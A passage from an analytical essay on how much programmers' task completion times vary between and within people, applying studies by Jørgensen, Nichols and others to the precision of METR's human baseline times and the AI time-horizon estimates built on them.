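Jørgensen had that for at least some tasks. His four data sets cover 21 tasks, all with solutions of acceptable quality. He tested which of six distributions best fitted each task. He analysed productivity (1 divided by the time) so that he could compare programmers with people in other occupations, where researchers usually measure output.

| Data set | Developers per task | Tasks | Average time | Standard deviation / mean of productivity | Best fit |
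|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian companies | 20 | 5 | 4 to 12 hours | 0.40 to 0.53 | Cutoff power law 5 |
| Training course | 494 | 10 | 3 to 7 hours | 0.51 to 0.84 | Lognormal 9, cutoff power law 1 |
| Offshoring companies | 15 to 96 | 5 | 8 to 40 minutes | 0.15 to 0.73 | Cutoff power law 3, lognormal 1, power law 1 |
| Web project | 16 | 1 | 41 hours | 0.71 | Cutoff power law 1 |

On average, the standard deviation of productivity was 0.55 times the mean, and the skewness was 1.79. The formula above gives 1.82 for a lognormal distribution with c = 0.55. The close agreement is partly luck, since the skewness of individual tasks ranged from 0.26 to 5.91.

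Jørgensen also reports that the top half of developers were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half, and that the 90th percentile was 3.98 times as productive as the 10th. These averages match his results for individual tasks only if one leaves out the offshoring companies. Over all 21 tasks, the figures are 2.27 and 3.61. A lognormal distribution with c = 0.55 would give 2.29 and 3.7, and an SF50 of 2.0, the same as Prechelt's typical value. (The 2.44 compares the average times of the two halves, so very long times affect it more than they affect SF50.)

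The smallest spread, 0.15, comes from the task with only 15 acceptable solutions, where the exclusions left a group of very similar people. Jørgensen had selected the web project's developers carefully, so he attributes its high spread to the project's complexity. One project with 16 people is weak evidence against Prechelt's finding that longer tasks do not increase the spread.

Since most of these developers knew they were in an experiment or a course, Jørgensen also asked 74 software professionals about their experience at work. They imagined seven colleagues doing the same task in a median of 40 hours, and estimated the times of the fastest and slowest. By their estimates, the fastest was on average 4.27 times as productive as the slowest. A lognormal distribution with the same spread as Jørgensen's data would typically give a ratio of 4.0 for a group of seven. These are impressions rather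 than timings, but they suggest that the experiments did not exaggerate the differences.

### Time and productivity can both lean right

Slow people can stretch the distribution of times to the right without stretching the distribution of productivity to the left. In the three-factor example, the four results in tasks per hour are 0.30, 0.67, 1.5 and 3.4, so the fastest person stands apart rather than the slowest.

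If the time t to complete a task is lognormal, productivity, 1/t, is lognormal too, so both are right-skewed. They also have the same log spread and the same ratio of standard deviation to mean. This is because the logarithm of 1/t is −log t, so taking the inverse mirrors the bell curve of the logarithms without changing its width. When Jørgensen converted his data back into times, they were also right-skewed, with a skewness between 1.28 and 1.79.

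He concludes that a company hiring someone for one fixed task gains most by avoiding the slowest people, because their hours are farthest from the middle. If it is hiring for a fixed number of hours instead, it gains most by finding the fastest, because their output is farthest from the middle. In a 40-hour week, the four people in the example would complete 12, 27, 60 and 135 tasks.

Other distributions change shape when one takes the inverse. If productivity followed an exponential distribution, for example, very fast people would be rare, but many people would have a productivity near zero. For very long times, doubling the time would only halve the chance of someone taking longer, and the average time would be infinite. A curve that fits productivity well can therefore describe completion times badly, unless it is lognormal.

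### Which curve fits best

The six distributions differ mainly in how many extremely productive people they allow. A power law allows the most, and Jørgensen associates it with advantages that grow faster than proportionally. The lognormal allows the next most and would result if the factors behind productivity multiplied together. The exponential distribution and the power law with an exponential cutoff have thinner tails and could arise if advantages bring diminishing returns. The normal and Weibull distributions would fit if the factors added up, or if something limited both how low and how high productivity could go.

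*Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) shows mathematically that the far tail of a lognormal falls towards zero much faster than that of a power law. In a lognormal with a log spread of 0.78, one person in 630 would be ten times as productive as the median, but fewer than one in 500 million would be a hundred times as productive. If the chance instead fell from one in 630 with the square of the multiple of the median, as it does in some power laws, one person in 63,000 would be a hundred times as productive.

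Jørgensen compared the distributions in pairs by how probable each made the observed data. If one was significantly better than all the others, he chose it. Otherwise, he chose the simplest of those that remained, counting the cutoff power law as simpler than the lognormal because it can take fewer shapes. He chose the lognormal for ten tasks, the cutoff power law for another ten, and an ordinary power law for the task with 15 finishers.

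The ten-to-ten tie between the lognormal and the cutoff power law is misleading, because all of the lognormal's wins were outright, while six of the cutoff power law's came from the tie-break. Those six include all five tasks from the Norwegian companies, where data from 20 people could not separate the cutoff power law from the lognormal or the Weibull. Among the 14 tasks with an outright winner, the lognormal leads by ten to four. But the same 494 people did nine of those ten tasks, so the nine results are not independent evidence for the lognormal.

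Jørgensen thinks recruitment largely determines the shape, because the same distribution usually fit best across the tasks within a data set. Group size could explain the pattern just as well. The lognormal was the outright best fit only on tasks with at least 96 people, while the cutoff power law was the outright best fit on four tasks with 16 to 74 people. Small groups contain few people from the far tail, which makes its thickness harder to judge.

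### Do fast developers pull further ahead?

Differences in productivity might also develop over a career. Productive people may get better assignments, learn more from them and become even more productive. This "rich get richer" mechanism, which researchers have proposed for other professions, can produce a lognormal distribution or one with an even thicker tail. If it applies here, differences should be larger among experienced people than among beginners.

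Jørgensen tested this by dividing the developers in his two suitable data sets into four groups by experience. In the Norwegian data, the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles fell from 2.48 in the least experienced group to 1.82 in the most experienced. In the training course data, it fell from 3.14 to 2.59. The standard deviation rose among course participants with more than ten years' experience, from about 0.4 times the mean to 0.58, but their skewness of 3.53 suggests that the increase comes from a few exceptionally productive people.

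Experience didn't make people faster overall either. Its correlation with productivity was −0.22 in the Norwegian data, which could be chance, and −0.27 in the course, which had too many people for a correlation that large to be chance.

This is reasonable evidence against the "rich get richer" explanation, but it compares different people at different stages instead of following the same people over time. If the most productive programmers move into management or don't take training courses, the experienced groups will be missing the people who pulled ahead. The Norwegian groups also had only about five people each.

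Jørgensen concludes that factors such as skill and motivation most plausibly reinforce each other, either by multiplying or in a somewhat weaker way. The fits are compatible with this but cannot establish it because, as he acknowledges, different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. A direct test would measure skill and familiarity separately and check whether unfamiliar code adds more minutes for a slow developer than for a fast one.

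### Are METR's baselines lognormal?

METR's tasks usually have only a few successful baselines each, too few to show the shape of the distribution. But the times can be pooled across tasks if each is first divided by the typical time for its task. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry models every baseline as the task's true length multiplied by lognormal noise, with the same spread for all tasks. He finds that this fits reasonably well, calling the QQ plots, which compare the sorted data with what the distribution predicts, "passable". He sees no clear sign that the spread varies, but says METR remains uncertain about the form of the noise.

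A data science student posted an informal reanalysis in a forum discussion that found a worse fit. After allowing for differences between tasks, the logarithms of the times still had a skewness of +1.09 and an excess kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute, of 8.2. Both would be zero for a lognormal distribution. The student then scored three models on how well they predicted timings left out of the fit, with higher scores being better.

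| Model of the times | Score |
|---|---|
| Student-t distribution for the logarithms | −1097.5 |
| Lognormal | −1164.9 |
| Weibull | −1219.3 |

The Student-t distribution resembles the normal but has thicker tails on both sides. Because it is symmetric, it must have fit best because of the extreme values, not the skew. The Weibull fit worst because the logarithms of Weibull times are always skewed to the left, whatever its parameters.

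Weibull distributions fit some other data better than lognormals do. *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) compared five distributions for the time to fix bugs in Eclipse, a programming environment, and found that the Weibull (also called the stretched exponential) fitted better than the lognormal. But those times come from different bugs, so they reflect differences between tasks as well as between people.

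The forum post's result deserves some weight because the gaps between the scores are large, but the post gives no margins of error for them. Pooling the tasks may also explain part of the result. If people vary more on some tasks than on others, the pooled logarithms will have thick tails even if the times on each task are lognormal. For instance, if half the tasks had a log spread of 0.4 and half had 1.03, the pooled spread would match METR's 0.78 and the excess kurtosis would be 1.6. That is well short of 8.2, so a few extreme times probably matter too.

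Some of the long times could have causes unrelated to how people solve problems. The mixture model for test questions has separate components for guessing, working, and being distracted or away. A timer that someone forgot to stop would have the same effect as being distracted or away. Reading time could also contribute to the right skew by limiting how quickly the fastest people can finish. Skewness is hard to estimate from so few baselines per task. When a task has only two, their logarithms are equally far above and below their average, so they cannot show any skew.

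A stronger check would need dozens of professionals on each of several METR tasks, with a record of how long the unsuccessful ones worked. The nearest substitute is Jørgensen's training course, where 494 people did every task, so no pooling was necessary. The lognormal fit best on nine of the ten tasks, so it reasonably describes how most people's times vary. The arithmetic mean is the summary most affected by whether it also fits the slowest few. If the logarithms of the times followed a Student-t distribution, the times would have no finite mean, and the sample average would not converge however many people took part.

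## Fast people and good days: variation between and within persons

A lognormal curve can fit the times of 494 people well without showing who would be slow again on the next task. Some people in the long tail are slow at most tasks, while others usually work at an ordinary speed but picked a bad approach on this one. An employer needs to distinguish between them before drawing conclusions from a work test, as does anyone who has one person attempt many tasks and uses the times to rate them.

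### Separating speed from luck

Suppose three developers each do the same three tasks, with these times in minutes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 120 | 30 | 100 | 71 |
| Developer B | 60 | 80 | 200 | 99 |
| Developer C | 90 | 100 | 400 | 153 |
| Geometric mean | 87 | 62 | 200 | 102 |

A is the slowest on Task 1 but the fastest over all three tasks. Timing more developers on Task 1 alone would not have revealed this, because that requires timing each person on several tasks.

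With several tasks, one can split each time into three parts:

log(time) = what the task demands − the person's speed + residual

The first term is the logarithm of the typical time for the task. A person's speed is how far the logarithms of their times usually fall below the typical ones, and the residual is what remains. Wim van der Linden's lognormal model of response times on test questions has the same form.

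In the example, Task 1 typically takes 87 minutes and A usually needs 0.69 times as long as the group, so A's predicted time is 60 minutes. A took 120 minutes, so the residual is a factor of two. From Task 1 alone, we would know only that A took 1.4 times the typical time, which would fit a slow person on a normal day as well as a fast person on a very bad day.

The residual includes luck, such as tiredness, interruptions and timing errors, but also a poor match between what a person knows and what the task needs. To separate the two, the same person would have to repeat the task, but they would remember the solution.

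### Ten tasks per person

Jørgensen fitted a model of this kind to the two data sets in which everyone had done every task. The model estimates a level for each task and treats people's speeds as draws from a normal distribution. It also estimates the variance of that distribution and the variance of the residuals. He used the logarithm of productivity, which has the same variance as the logarithm of time.

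| | Norwegian companies | Training course |
|---|---|---|
| People and tasks | 20 people, 5 tasks | 494 people, 10 tasks |
| Variance between people | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Variance within people | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Share within people | 36% | 37% |
| Log spread between people | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Log spread within people | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Jørgensen's abstract gives the within-person share as about 30 per cent, but both results are closer to the "about one-third" he gives elsewhere. The remaining 63 or 64 per cent is also the expected correlation between the logarithms of people's times on any two of the tasks. Someone who takes four times the typical time on one task should therefore take about 2.4 times the typical time on the next (4 to the power 0.63), and someone who takes half the typical time should next take about 65 per cent of it. Jørgensen warns that this makes star performers hard to find,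 because the best results in a test usually include some good luck.

However, he overcorrects for luck. He estimates the lasting differences by multiplying the ratio of standard deviation to mean, 0.55, by 0.64, which gives 0.35. But 64 per cent is a share of the variance, so the standard deviation should be multiplied by the square root of that share. For lognormal times, the corrected ratio is about 0.43. Lasting differences are therefore almost four fifths as wide as the observed ones, not two thirds, as he concludes.

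William Nichols, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, had already analysed the training course data in a 2019 article. The course teaches the Personal Software Process, in which developers record their own working time, program size and defects to improve their work. From about 3,800 students, Nichols selected the 494 who used C and finished all ten exercises. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, a blog post based on the article, he attributes about half of the variation to differences within individual programmers.

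Of the 494 programmers in Nichols's data, 482 finished at least one exercise in less than the average time, and 415 took longer than average at least once. On single exercises, the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Over the whole course the ratio was about 17, because good and bad days partly cancel out. Nichols also ranked everyone on each exercise, and a programmer's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart on average, about half the length of the list.

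Nichols's within-person share of one half is higher than Jørgensen's 37 per cent partly because Nichols compared each person's time with the average for the exercise without taking logarithms, which gives the longest times more weight. If times are lognormal with Jørgensen's variances, about 41 per cent of the variance in the unlogged times is within people. The ranks also fit the lower share better. A share of 37 per cent would put the best and worst ranks about 260 places apart on average, and a share of one half would put them about 300 apart.

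Nichols advises managers not to rank programmers by individual productivity because the measurements are "mostly noise". Even after ten exercises, he writes, one cannot confidently distinguish most programmers from about half of their peers. Jørgensen's variances give the same result for a programmer in the middle of the group, but they also imply that about 94 per cent of the variance in ten-task averages reflects lasting differences. These averages can therefore distinguish fast people from slow ones, but cannot reliably rank those in the middle. Nichols's warning applies much better to a ranking based on one or two tasks.

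According to Nichols, none of the early studies of programmer differences separated variation between people from variation within each person. He mentions only that Curtis's small 1981 study of debugging times suggested that the same developer's times varied a great deal from task to task.

### What the course measured

Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, used a larger part of the course data, covering 1,356 developers and five programming languages. They do not estimate the within-person share of variation, but they describe how the times were recorded. Developers logged their direct working time in minutes, and instructors checked each record for consistency before accepting an exercise. An earlier study of ten developers who kept such records on paper found errors in 5 per cent of the data, mostly in calculations and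 copying. Timing errors of this size are unlikely to explain much of the variation within people.

The design of the exercises could raise or lower the share. Most of them involved statistical calculations, and some built on earlier ones. The tenth, for example, reused a linked list from the first and an integration routine from the fifth. A developer who had written those parts well would save time later, and the saving would appear in the model as personal speed. The course also taught new planning and review methods between exercises. If some people adapted to them faster than others, their relative speeds changed during the course, which would appear in the model as variation within people.

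Shrikanth and colleagues found no correlation between how many lines people wrote per hour and how many coding defects they recorded, which suggests that the faster people were not more careless. This is only indirect evidence about completion time, since a programmer can write many lines per hour and still take longer by writing a longer program.

Years of experience did not explain the lasting differences either. Developers with at least three years' experience wrote more lines per hour than less experienced ones only in Java and C++. It is also unclear how experienced the 494 C programmers were, because Nichols writes that half had less than a year's experience, while Jørgensen gives a median of four years.

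### General skill and knowledge of the language

Everyone in the course could use the language they knew best. Participants in the *Echoes of AI* experiment had to use Java, and some had never worked on a Java web application or had not used Java for years. In the part where everyone worked without AI, the median times of the two groups were 136 and 173 minutes. One participant took 12 hours, plus about six more optionally preparing their working environment. They rated themselves a beginner in Java and said they mainly worked in other languages. The developer who took 13 hours was returning to Java after years away and rated themselves advanced.

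These two people placed themselves at opposite ends of the skill scale but took almost the same time. The questionnaire defined "advanced" as being able to design and build a complex system, an ability that probably lasts longer than detailed knowledge of a language and its tools. Another participant had 30 years' experience in development but had not programmed in Java for 15. This participant completed a different task in four and a half hours with an AI assistant, and believed it would have taken much longer without one. In the study's statistical model, advanced Java developers were an estimated 21 per cent faster than beginners on that task, with a plausible range from 60 per cent faster to 34 per cent slower.

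The choice of tasks determines whether such knowledge counts towards personal speed or the residual in the person-and-task model, so a person has a speed only relative to some set of tasks. If every task uses Java, someone who doesn't know it will be slow throughout, and their estimated personal speed will be low. If the tasks use ten different languages, the same person will be slow on one and perhaps quick on the others, so the effect of not knowing Java will appear in the residual.

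The tasks within each of Jørgensen's two data sets are similar. The course exercises were all in C, and the Norwegian developers made five changes to the same Java web system. A more varied set of tasks would probably have a within-person share above 37 per cent, because some tasks would fall within a person's expertise and others outside it.

Interruptions could also make one person's times vary. Participants in the Java experiment who took breaks needed 2.7 times as long as those who worked straight through, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 5.2. But this doesn't show that breaks slowed them down, since longer jobs are more likely to be interrupted. Many of these participants' working times were also their own estimates, because the times the system recorded included the breaks.

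### Ticket times in companies

Companies rarely give the same task to several people, but they have records of ordinary work. Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025), in *No Silver Bullets*, analysed a year of such records from 11,398 people in 216 organisations. They measured cycle time, the time between the opening and closing of a ticket (an entry for a piece of work in a tracking system). Each of their 55,619 observations is one person's median cycle time for the tickets opened in a given month.

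Cycle time is very different from working time because it includes nights, weekends, work on other tickets and waiting for a colleague's review. The overall median was 13 days, but few of those tickets can have taken 13 days of work. Someone with many meetings may have long cycle times even if they code quickly. Flournoy and colleagues estimate that people who coded on one more day a week closed their tickets about two days sooner. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that cycle time depends on availability as well as speed.

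The log spread between people in the same organisation was 0.65, after allowing for coding days, collaboration and other factors. The spread between one person's months was larger, at about 1.14 for a typical organisation, based on the estimated shape of the Weibull distribution the study uses to model them. Variation within people therefore made up about three quarters of the variance within an organisation, twice its share in the course data.

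The study shows that a month of ticket times is a poor guide to how fast someone works, even relative to colleagues in the same company. Developers are not necessarily less consistent at work than in a course, though. They do different tasks every month, and the model has no measure of how hard each ticket was, so it also counts differences in difficulty as variation within the person.

It also found that developers whose work included a high share of bug fixes had longer cycle times than others, but that an individual's cycle times were shorter in months with more bug fixes than usual. The authors suggest that people who specialise in bugs may get the hardest ones, while an occasional month of bug fixing may consist of many small repairs. Comparing developers with each other could not have revealed the second pattern, however large the sample.

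### One person, many tasks

METR's log spread of 0.78 combines both kinds of variation. To see what it might consist of, suppose that 30 per cent of the variance lies within people, the lower of Jørgensen's figures. Variances add up but standard deviations do not, so one has to divide the square of the log spread:

between people: √(0.70 × 0.78²) ≈ 0.65

within people: √(0.30 × 0.78²) ≈ 0.43

This calculation takes the total from METR's baseliners and the share from unrelated data on Norwegian consultants and people on a training course. The cycle-time study also gives 0.65, but this is a coincidence. With a share of 37 per cent, the two spreads would be 0.62 and 0.47, and with Nichols's share of one half, both would be 0.55.

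Converted to factors, 0.65 and 0.43 are about 1.9 and 1.5. A typical fast person would need a little over half the usual time across all tasks. On any one task, luck and knowledge would typically raise or lower that time by a factor of about 1.5.

Suppose an organisation wants to know how long 20 tasks take and can collect only 20 timings. It could have one person do all the tasks or give each task to a different person. The table shows the typical error in the results (one standard deviation), expressed as a factor.

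| | One task's time | Ratio of two tasks' times | Overall level of the 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person does all 20 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 people do one each | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Having one person do both tasks is better for comparing them. A fast person is fast on both, so their speed cancels out of the ratio of the two times and only the residuals distort it. If different people do the tasks, one task can look twice as long as the other because a slower person did it.

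Using a single person is much worse for estimating the overall level of task lengths. Good and bad luck average out over 20 tasks, but personal speed affects all of them in the same direction, so adding another hundred tasks would not help. If the person works twice as fast as a typical professional, every task length will be half what it should be, and so will an AI agent's 50% time horizon calculated from those lengths. This would not affect a comparison between two agents, because both horizons would shrink by the same factor.

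Having four people each do all 20 tasks, rather than one, would reduce the error in the overall level from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.4, but it would take four times as much work. It takes less work to have the one person also do a few tasks that many other people have been timed on. Five such tasks would be enough to estimate the person's speed to within a factor of about 1.2 and correct their times on all the others. The correction works only if the five tasks resemble the rest. A Java specialist timed on five Java tasks would look fast, and correcting for that speed would make tasks in other languages seem longer than they are.

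## Human baselines collected for AI agent tasks

METR spreads its tasks over many people, each of whom attempts only a few, so that its estimates don't depend on one person's speed. For HCAST, the collection behind most of its longer tasks, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each, according to *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critical article drawing on METR's papers. This helps in estimating the overall level of task lengths, but it leaves few timings for any one task.

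### How METR times people

METR recruited the baseliners, who are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. According to Kwa and colleagues, the baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. A program scores each submission. When scoring is graded rather than pass or fail, baseliners aim for a target score, which is also the pass mark for agents.

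This set-up would be too slow for tasks of a few seconds, because starting and submitting a run can take tens of seconds. METR timed its own staff on 66 such tasks in a web app, including one where they had to pick the file most likely to contain a password. The timer started after the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Times on the shortest tasks therefore leave out most of the reading, unlike those on longer tasks.

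Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Suppose someone on $80 an hour attempts a task that takes baseliners two hours on average. The success bonus is half the hourly rate times the average time, or $80. The fastest person also gets the full rate times the average time, or $160. Someone with no chance of being fastest would earn $160 by succeeding after one hour and $320 after three.

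Witkin concludes that the payment scheme gave most baseliners an incentive to work slowly. Taking longer did raise the total pay for a task, but it lowered the hourly rate, from $160 for someone who took one hour to about $107 for someone who took three. Anyone with another task waiting would therefore earn more by finishing quickly. Kwa and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that the scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Which effect was stronger depends on how much other work the baseliners could get.

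Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes but give two totals for the attempts. The main text gives 558 for HCAST and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, while an appendix gives about 460 for the HCAST tasks used in the study. The success rate would be 51 per cent with the first total and 62 per cent with the second. The paper does not explain the difference. The extra hundred or so attempts could be from RE-Bench, where people had no target to reach and so could not add to the successes. That would explain why both passages give 286. However, 558 is also very close to the 563 attempts on the whole of HCAST, so the main text may include attempts on tasks that the study left out.

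The precision of a task length depends on the number of successes rather than attempts. Researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, so the 286 successes cover the other 76, an average of a little under four per task. Witkin's figure of about three comes from dividing by all 97.

### How precise a task length is

Barry, whose March 2026 note for METR models baseline times as lognormal, also estimated how far single runs fall from a task's true length. The true length here is the geometric mean of the times METR would get from an unlimited number of similar baseliners. He estimated a log spread of 0.78, using only tasks with more than one successful run.

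Four runs say little about the spread on one task, but because his model uses the same spread for all tasks, Barry can combine them. Suppose two people took 30 and 90 minutes on a task. The geometric mean is 52 minutes, and each logarithm lies 0.55 from the average. The squares of these distances add up to 0.60. Dividing by one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root, gives a log spread of 0.78. This pair therefore shows exactly the typical spread, but another pair might differ by a factor of 1.2 or 10. Combining the tasks means adding up all the squares before dividing:

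σ² = (sum of squared distances from each task's average) / (number of runs − number of tasks)

With 286 runs on 76 tasks, the denominator would be 210. If the times are lognormal, that is enough to place σ between about 0.70 and 0.86 with 95 per cent confidence. With tails as thick as the earlier forum reanalysis found, the range would be roughly 0.6 to 0.95. (Barry worked with a later and larger set of tasks, so his numbers would differ somewhat.)

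Subtracting the number of tasks matters because a task's average lies in the middle of its own runs, so the runs look closer to the true length than they are. Without the subtraction, the spread for the pair above would be 0.55 instead of 0.78. Barry writes that he used the geometric means in place of the true lengths, but he does not give his formula. If he did not correct for this, the real spread could be as much as 0.91.

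Taking 0.78 at face value, 80 per cent of single runs should fall within a factor of 2.7 of the true length, which Barry rounds to 3. The 2.7 comes from the normal curve, where 80 per cent of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. Averaging the logarithms of n independent runs divides the spread by √n, so the factor becomes

e^(1.28 × 0.78 / √n)

| Successful runs | Log spread of the geometric mean | 80% within a factor of | Range around 60 minutes |
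|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.7 | 22 to 163 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 30 to 122 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 34 to 107 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 38 to 94 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 44 to 82 |

A second run improves the estimate of a task's length more than the next three combined. METR would need about six successful runs to estimate the length within a factor of 1.5, and about 20 to get within 1.25. With two or three runs, a task listed at one hour could easily be a 40-minute or 90-minute task, and tasks listed at 45 and 60 minutes could well be in the wrong order.

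### Tasks that nobody was timed on

When METR has no successful baseline for a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Kwa and colleagues based such estimates partly on test runs that did not follow the baseline rules and on similar tasks with measured times. Barry compared estimates with successful baselines collected later for the same tasks. He found a log spread of 1.05, so 80 per cent of estimates should lie within a factor of 4 of the true length. An estimate is therefore less precise than timing one person. In an earlier forum comment, Barry recalled being told that only about 60 per cent of estimates on some tasks were within a factor of 3 of the baseline times, which would mean a log spread of about 1.3.

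Estimates can also be biased. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues timed baseliners on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, and the baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two issues estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimate. The estimates for the easy issues probably fail because a newcomer has to learn about the code before making even a small change.

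METR relies most on estimated human times for the longest tasks, which are the most expensive to time. When it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but only five of those had measured human times. Barry has said he is surprised that critics do not discuss the estimated tasks more.

Random errors in task lengths tend to make the longest listed times too high, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to be listed among the longest. An agent that completes a four-hour task listed at 16 hours gets credit for a 16-hour task. This should make the 50% time horizons of the strongest agents too long.

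Barry measured the effect in two ways. First, he capped every task length at eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 per cent. Second, he added more noise of the same kind to the task lengths, recalculated the horizons, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, the second method lowered the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

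That correction is very uncertain. Doubling the noise variance sometimes left the model's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150 per cent. Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent for the strongest models. He considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### Why the spread is wider than in older experiments

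A log spread of 0.78 corresponds to an SF50 of about 2.9, while Prechelt found about 2 in the older experiments. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, which assumes lognormal times. A few extreme times can raise the log spread without moving the slower and faster halves much further apart. If the tails were as thick as in the forum reanalysis, a log spread of 0.78 would correspond to an SF50 of about 2.4.

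If the difference is real, a large additional source of variation must have widened the log spread from 0.51, the typical value in the older experiments, to 0.78. That source would need a log spread of about 0.59.

Mixing specialists and non-specialists could produce that much variation. Kwa and colleagues tried to match people with suitable tasks, but acknowledge that the people's skills varied significantly and that the matching was unlikely to be perfect. If half of the successful runs on a task came from people outside their specialism, who took three times as long as the specialists, that alone would raise the log spread from 0.51 to 0.75. Differences of this size are plausible, because the people who maintained METR's own code fixed issues in it 5 to 18 times as fast as baseliners did. In Jørgensen's training course data, where everyone could use a language they knew well, the log spread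 was only about 0.59.

Unfamiliar tools also help explain the spread in completion times. In the 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. This widens the ratios between people's times only if some spend a much larger share of their time on it than others, which is likely when their backgrounds differ.

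Reading time is a weaker explanation, because it narrows the spread unless some people have far more trouble with the instructions than others. Either effect should be strongest on short tasks, but Barry saw no clear sign that the spread varies with task length.

The pay scheme could have either widened or narrowed the spread of times. People who expected to win the speed bonus had a reason to hurry, while others could take their time, which would widen the spread. But the scheme also encouraged people to give up, and losing those people probably narrows it. The kind of task probably matters too, since Prechelt found the widest spreads in programming. The best explanation seems to be uneven expertise, with a few extreme times exaggerating the difference. Timing specialists and non-specialists on the same tasks would test this directly.

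### Research tasks with a fixed time

It is harder to say when someone has finished an open-ended research task, because a better result is nearly always possible. RE-Bench therefore fixes the time instead of the goal. Kwa and colleagues used its machine learning tasks, in which people have eight hours to get the highest score they can. One task is to make a training program run faster without changing its behaviour. Another is to repair a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

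METR gives RE-Bench tasks a length of eight hours and sets the pass mark for an agent at the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. The length of an HCAST task is instead the typical time of people who reached the target. If the RE-Bench scores were symmetrical around the average, about half of the people would miss the pass mark after eight hours. Kwa and colleagues also caution that these human scores may be too high because the baseliners could use AI tools.

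Differences between people show up in their scores, but Kwa and colleagues use only the average score. The scores are also on different scales. The score for the training program is the logarithm of its running time, while the score for a competition programming task is the percentage of problems solved. The spread in log seconds on one cannot be compared with the spread in percentage points on the other.

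Even on one task, the spread in people's scores cannot be converted into a spread in times. Suppose one person halves a program's running time in eight hours and another cuts it to a quarter of the original. The second has made twice as much progress on a logarithmic scale, but doesn't necessarily work twice as fast. The first may have halved the running time within an hour and then got stuck. They might reach a quarter of the original after nine hours, or never. Comparing speeds would require choosing a score and recording when each person first reached it, or that they never did.

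In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein of METR describes eight hours as roughly what machine learning engineers need to do "decently well" on RE-Bench tasks. Eight hours is therefore a reasonable label for the size of these tasks, but it does not distinguish between them. A forum commenter, chelsea, found that the human times in METR's data explained 48 per cent of the variation in difficulty for AI models among HCAST tasks, but only 1 per cent among RE-Bench tasks, whose times are all close to eight hours.

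These few labels can greatly affect the results. When Barry left out METR's public tasks, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the current collection, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. He traced the drop to the model's high scores on RE-Bench.

### The dispute over who was timed

Witkin argues that METR cannot generalise to "humans" from about three people per task, recruited through one social network and often working outside their field. He thinks specialists would be much faster, and that METR's task lengths, and the time horizons based on them, are therefore too long. METR did not comment on his article before publication, but its staff have discussed most of these points elsewhere.

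Rein says METR wants people who would plausibly do such work in the real world, because timing a random person would reveal little. METR accepts that its task lengths probably overestimate how long experts take, since professionals usually know more about the project they are working on. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. One of the study's main authors, writing for METR, adds that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners, and that keeping the procedure consistent mattered most. "Humans" is a poor name for the specific population METR has in mind.

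The small sample is less of a problem than Witkin suggests, at least for the overall level of task lengths. Suppose 70 of the 140 people produced the 286 successful runs, in roughly equal shares. With the earlier split between lasting speed and luck (log spreads of 0.65 and 0.43), chance differences between people would shift the overall level by only about 8 per cent. Recruiting more people in the same way would reduce this error, but would not correct the estimate if METR's contacts are consistently faster or slower than other professionals.

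METR's published confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times, as Witkin says and Barry's note confirms. But Witkin goes too far in claiming that nobody could calculate this uncertainty because the same people attempted several tasks. Jørgensen's model deals with that situation by using separate terms for people and tasks.

The more important disagreement is about how fast horizons grow. If specialists were three times as fast on every task, all horizons would be a third as long but would double just as often. Witkin replies that specialists probably save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the growth "much shallower". The METR author answers that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so such an error would not change the doubling time much.

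A 10,000-fold range in task length is 13.3 doublings. If specialists were no faster on the shortest tasks but four times as fast on the longest, the range would be 2,500-fold, or 11.3 doublings. If AI agents had covered the original range at one doubling every seven months, the corrected doubling time would be 8.2 months, which is noticeably slower but still rapid growth.

METR's answer is weaker for recent progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12, which is only 3.6 doublings. If the tasks at the upper end are half as long as listed, one of those doublings disappears and the doubling time is almost 40 per cent longer. The METR author cites a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so errors in their estimated lengths could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

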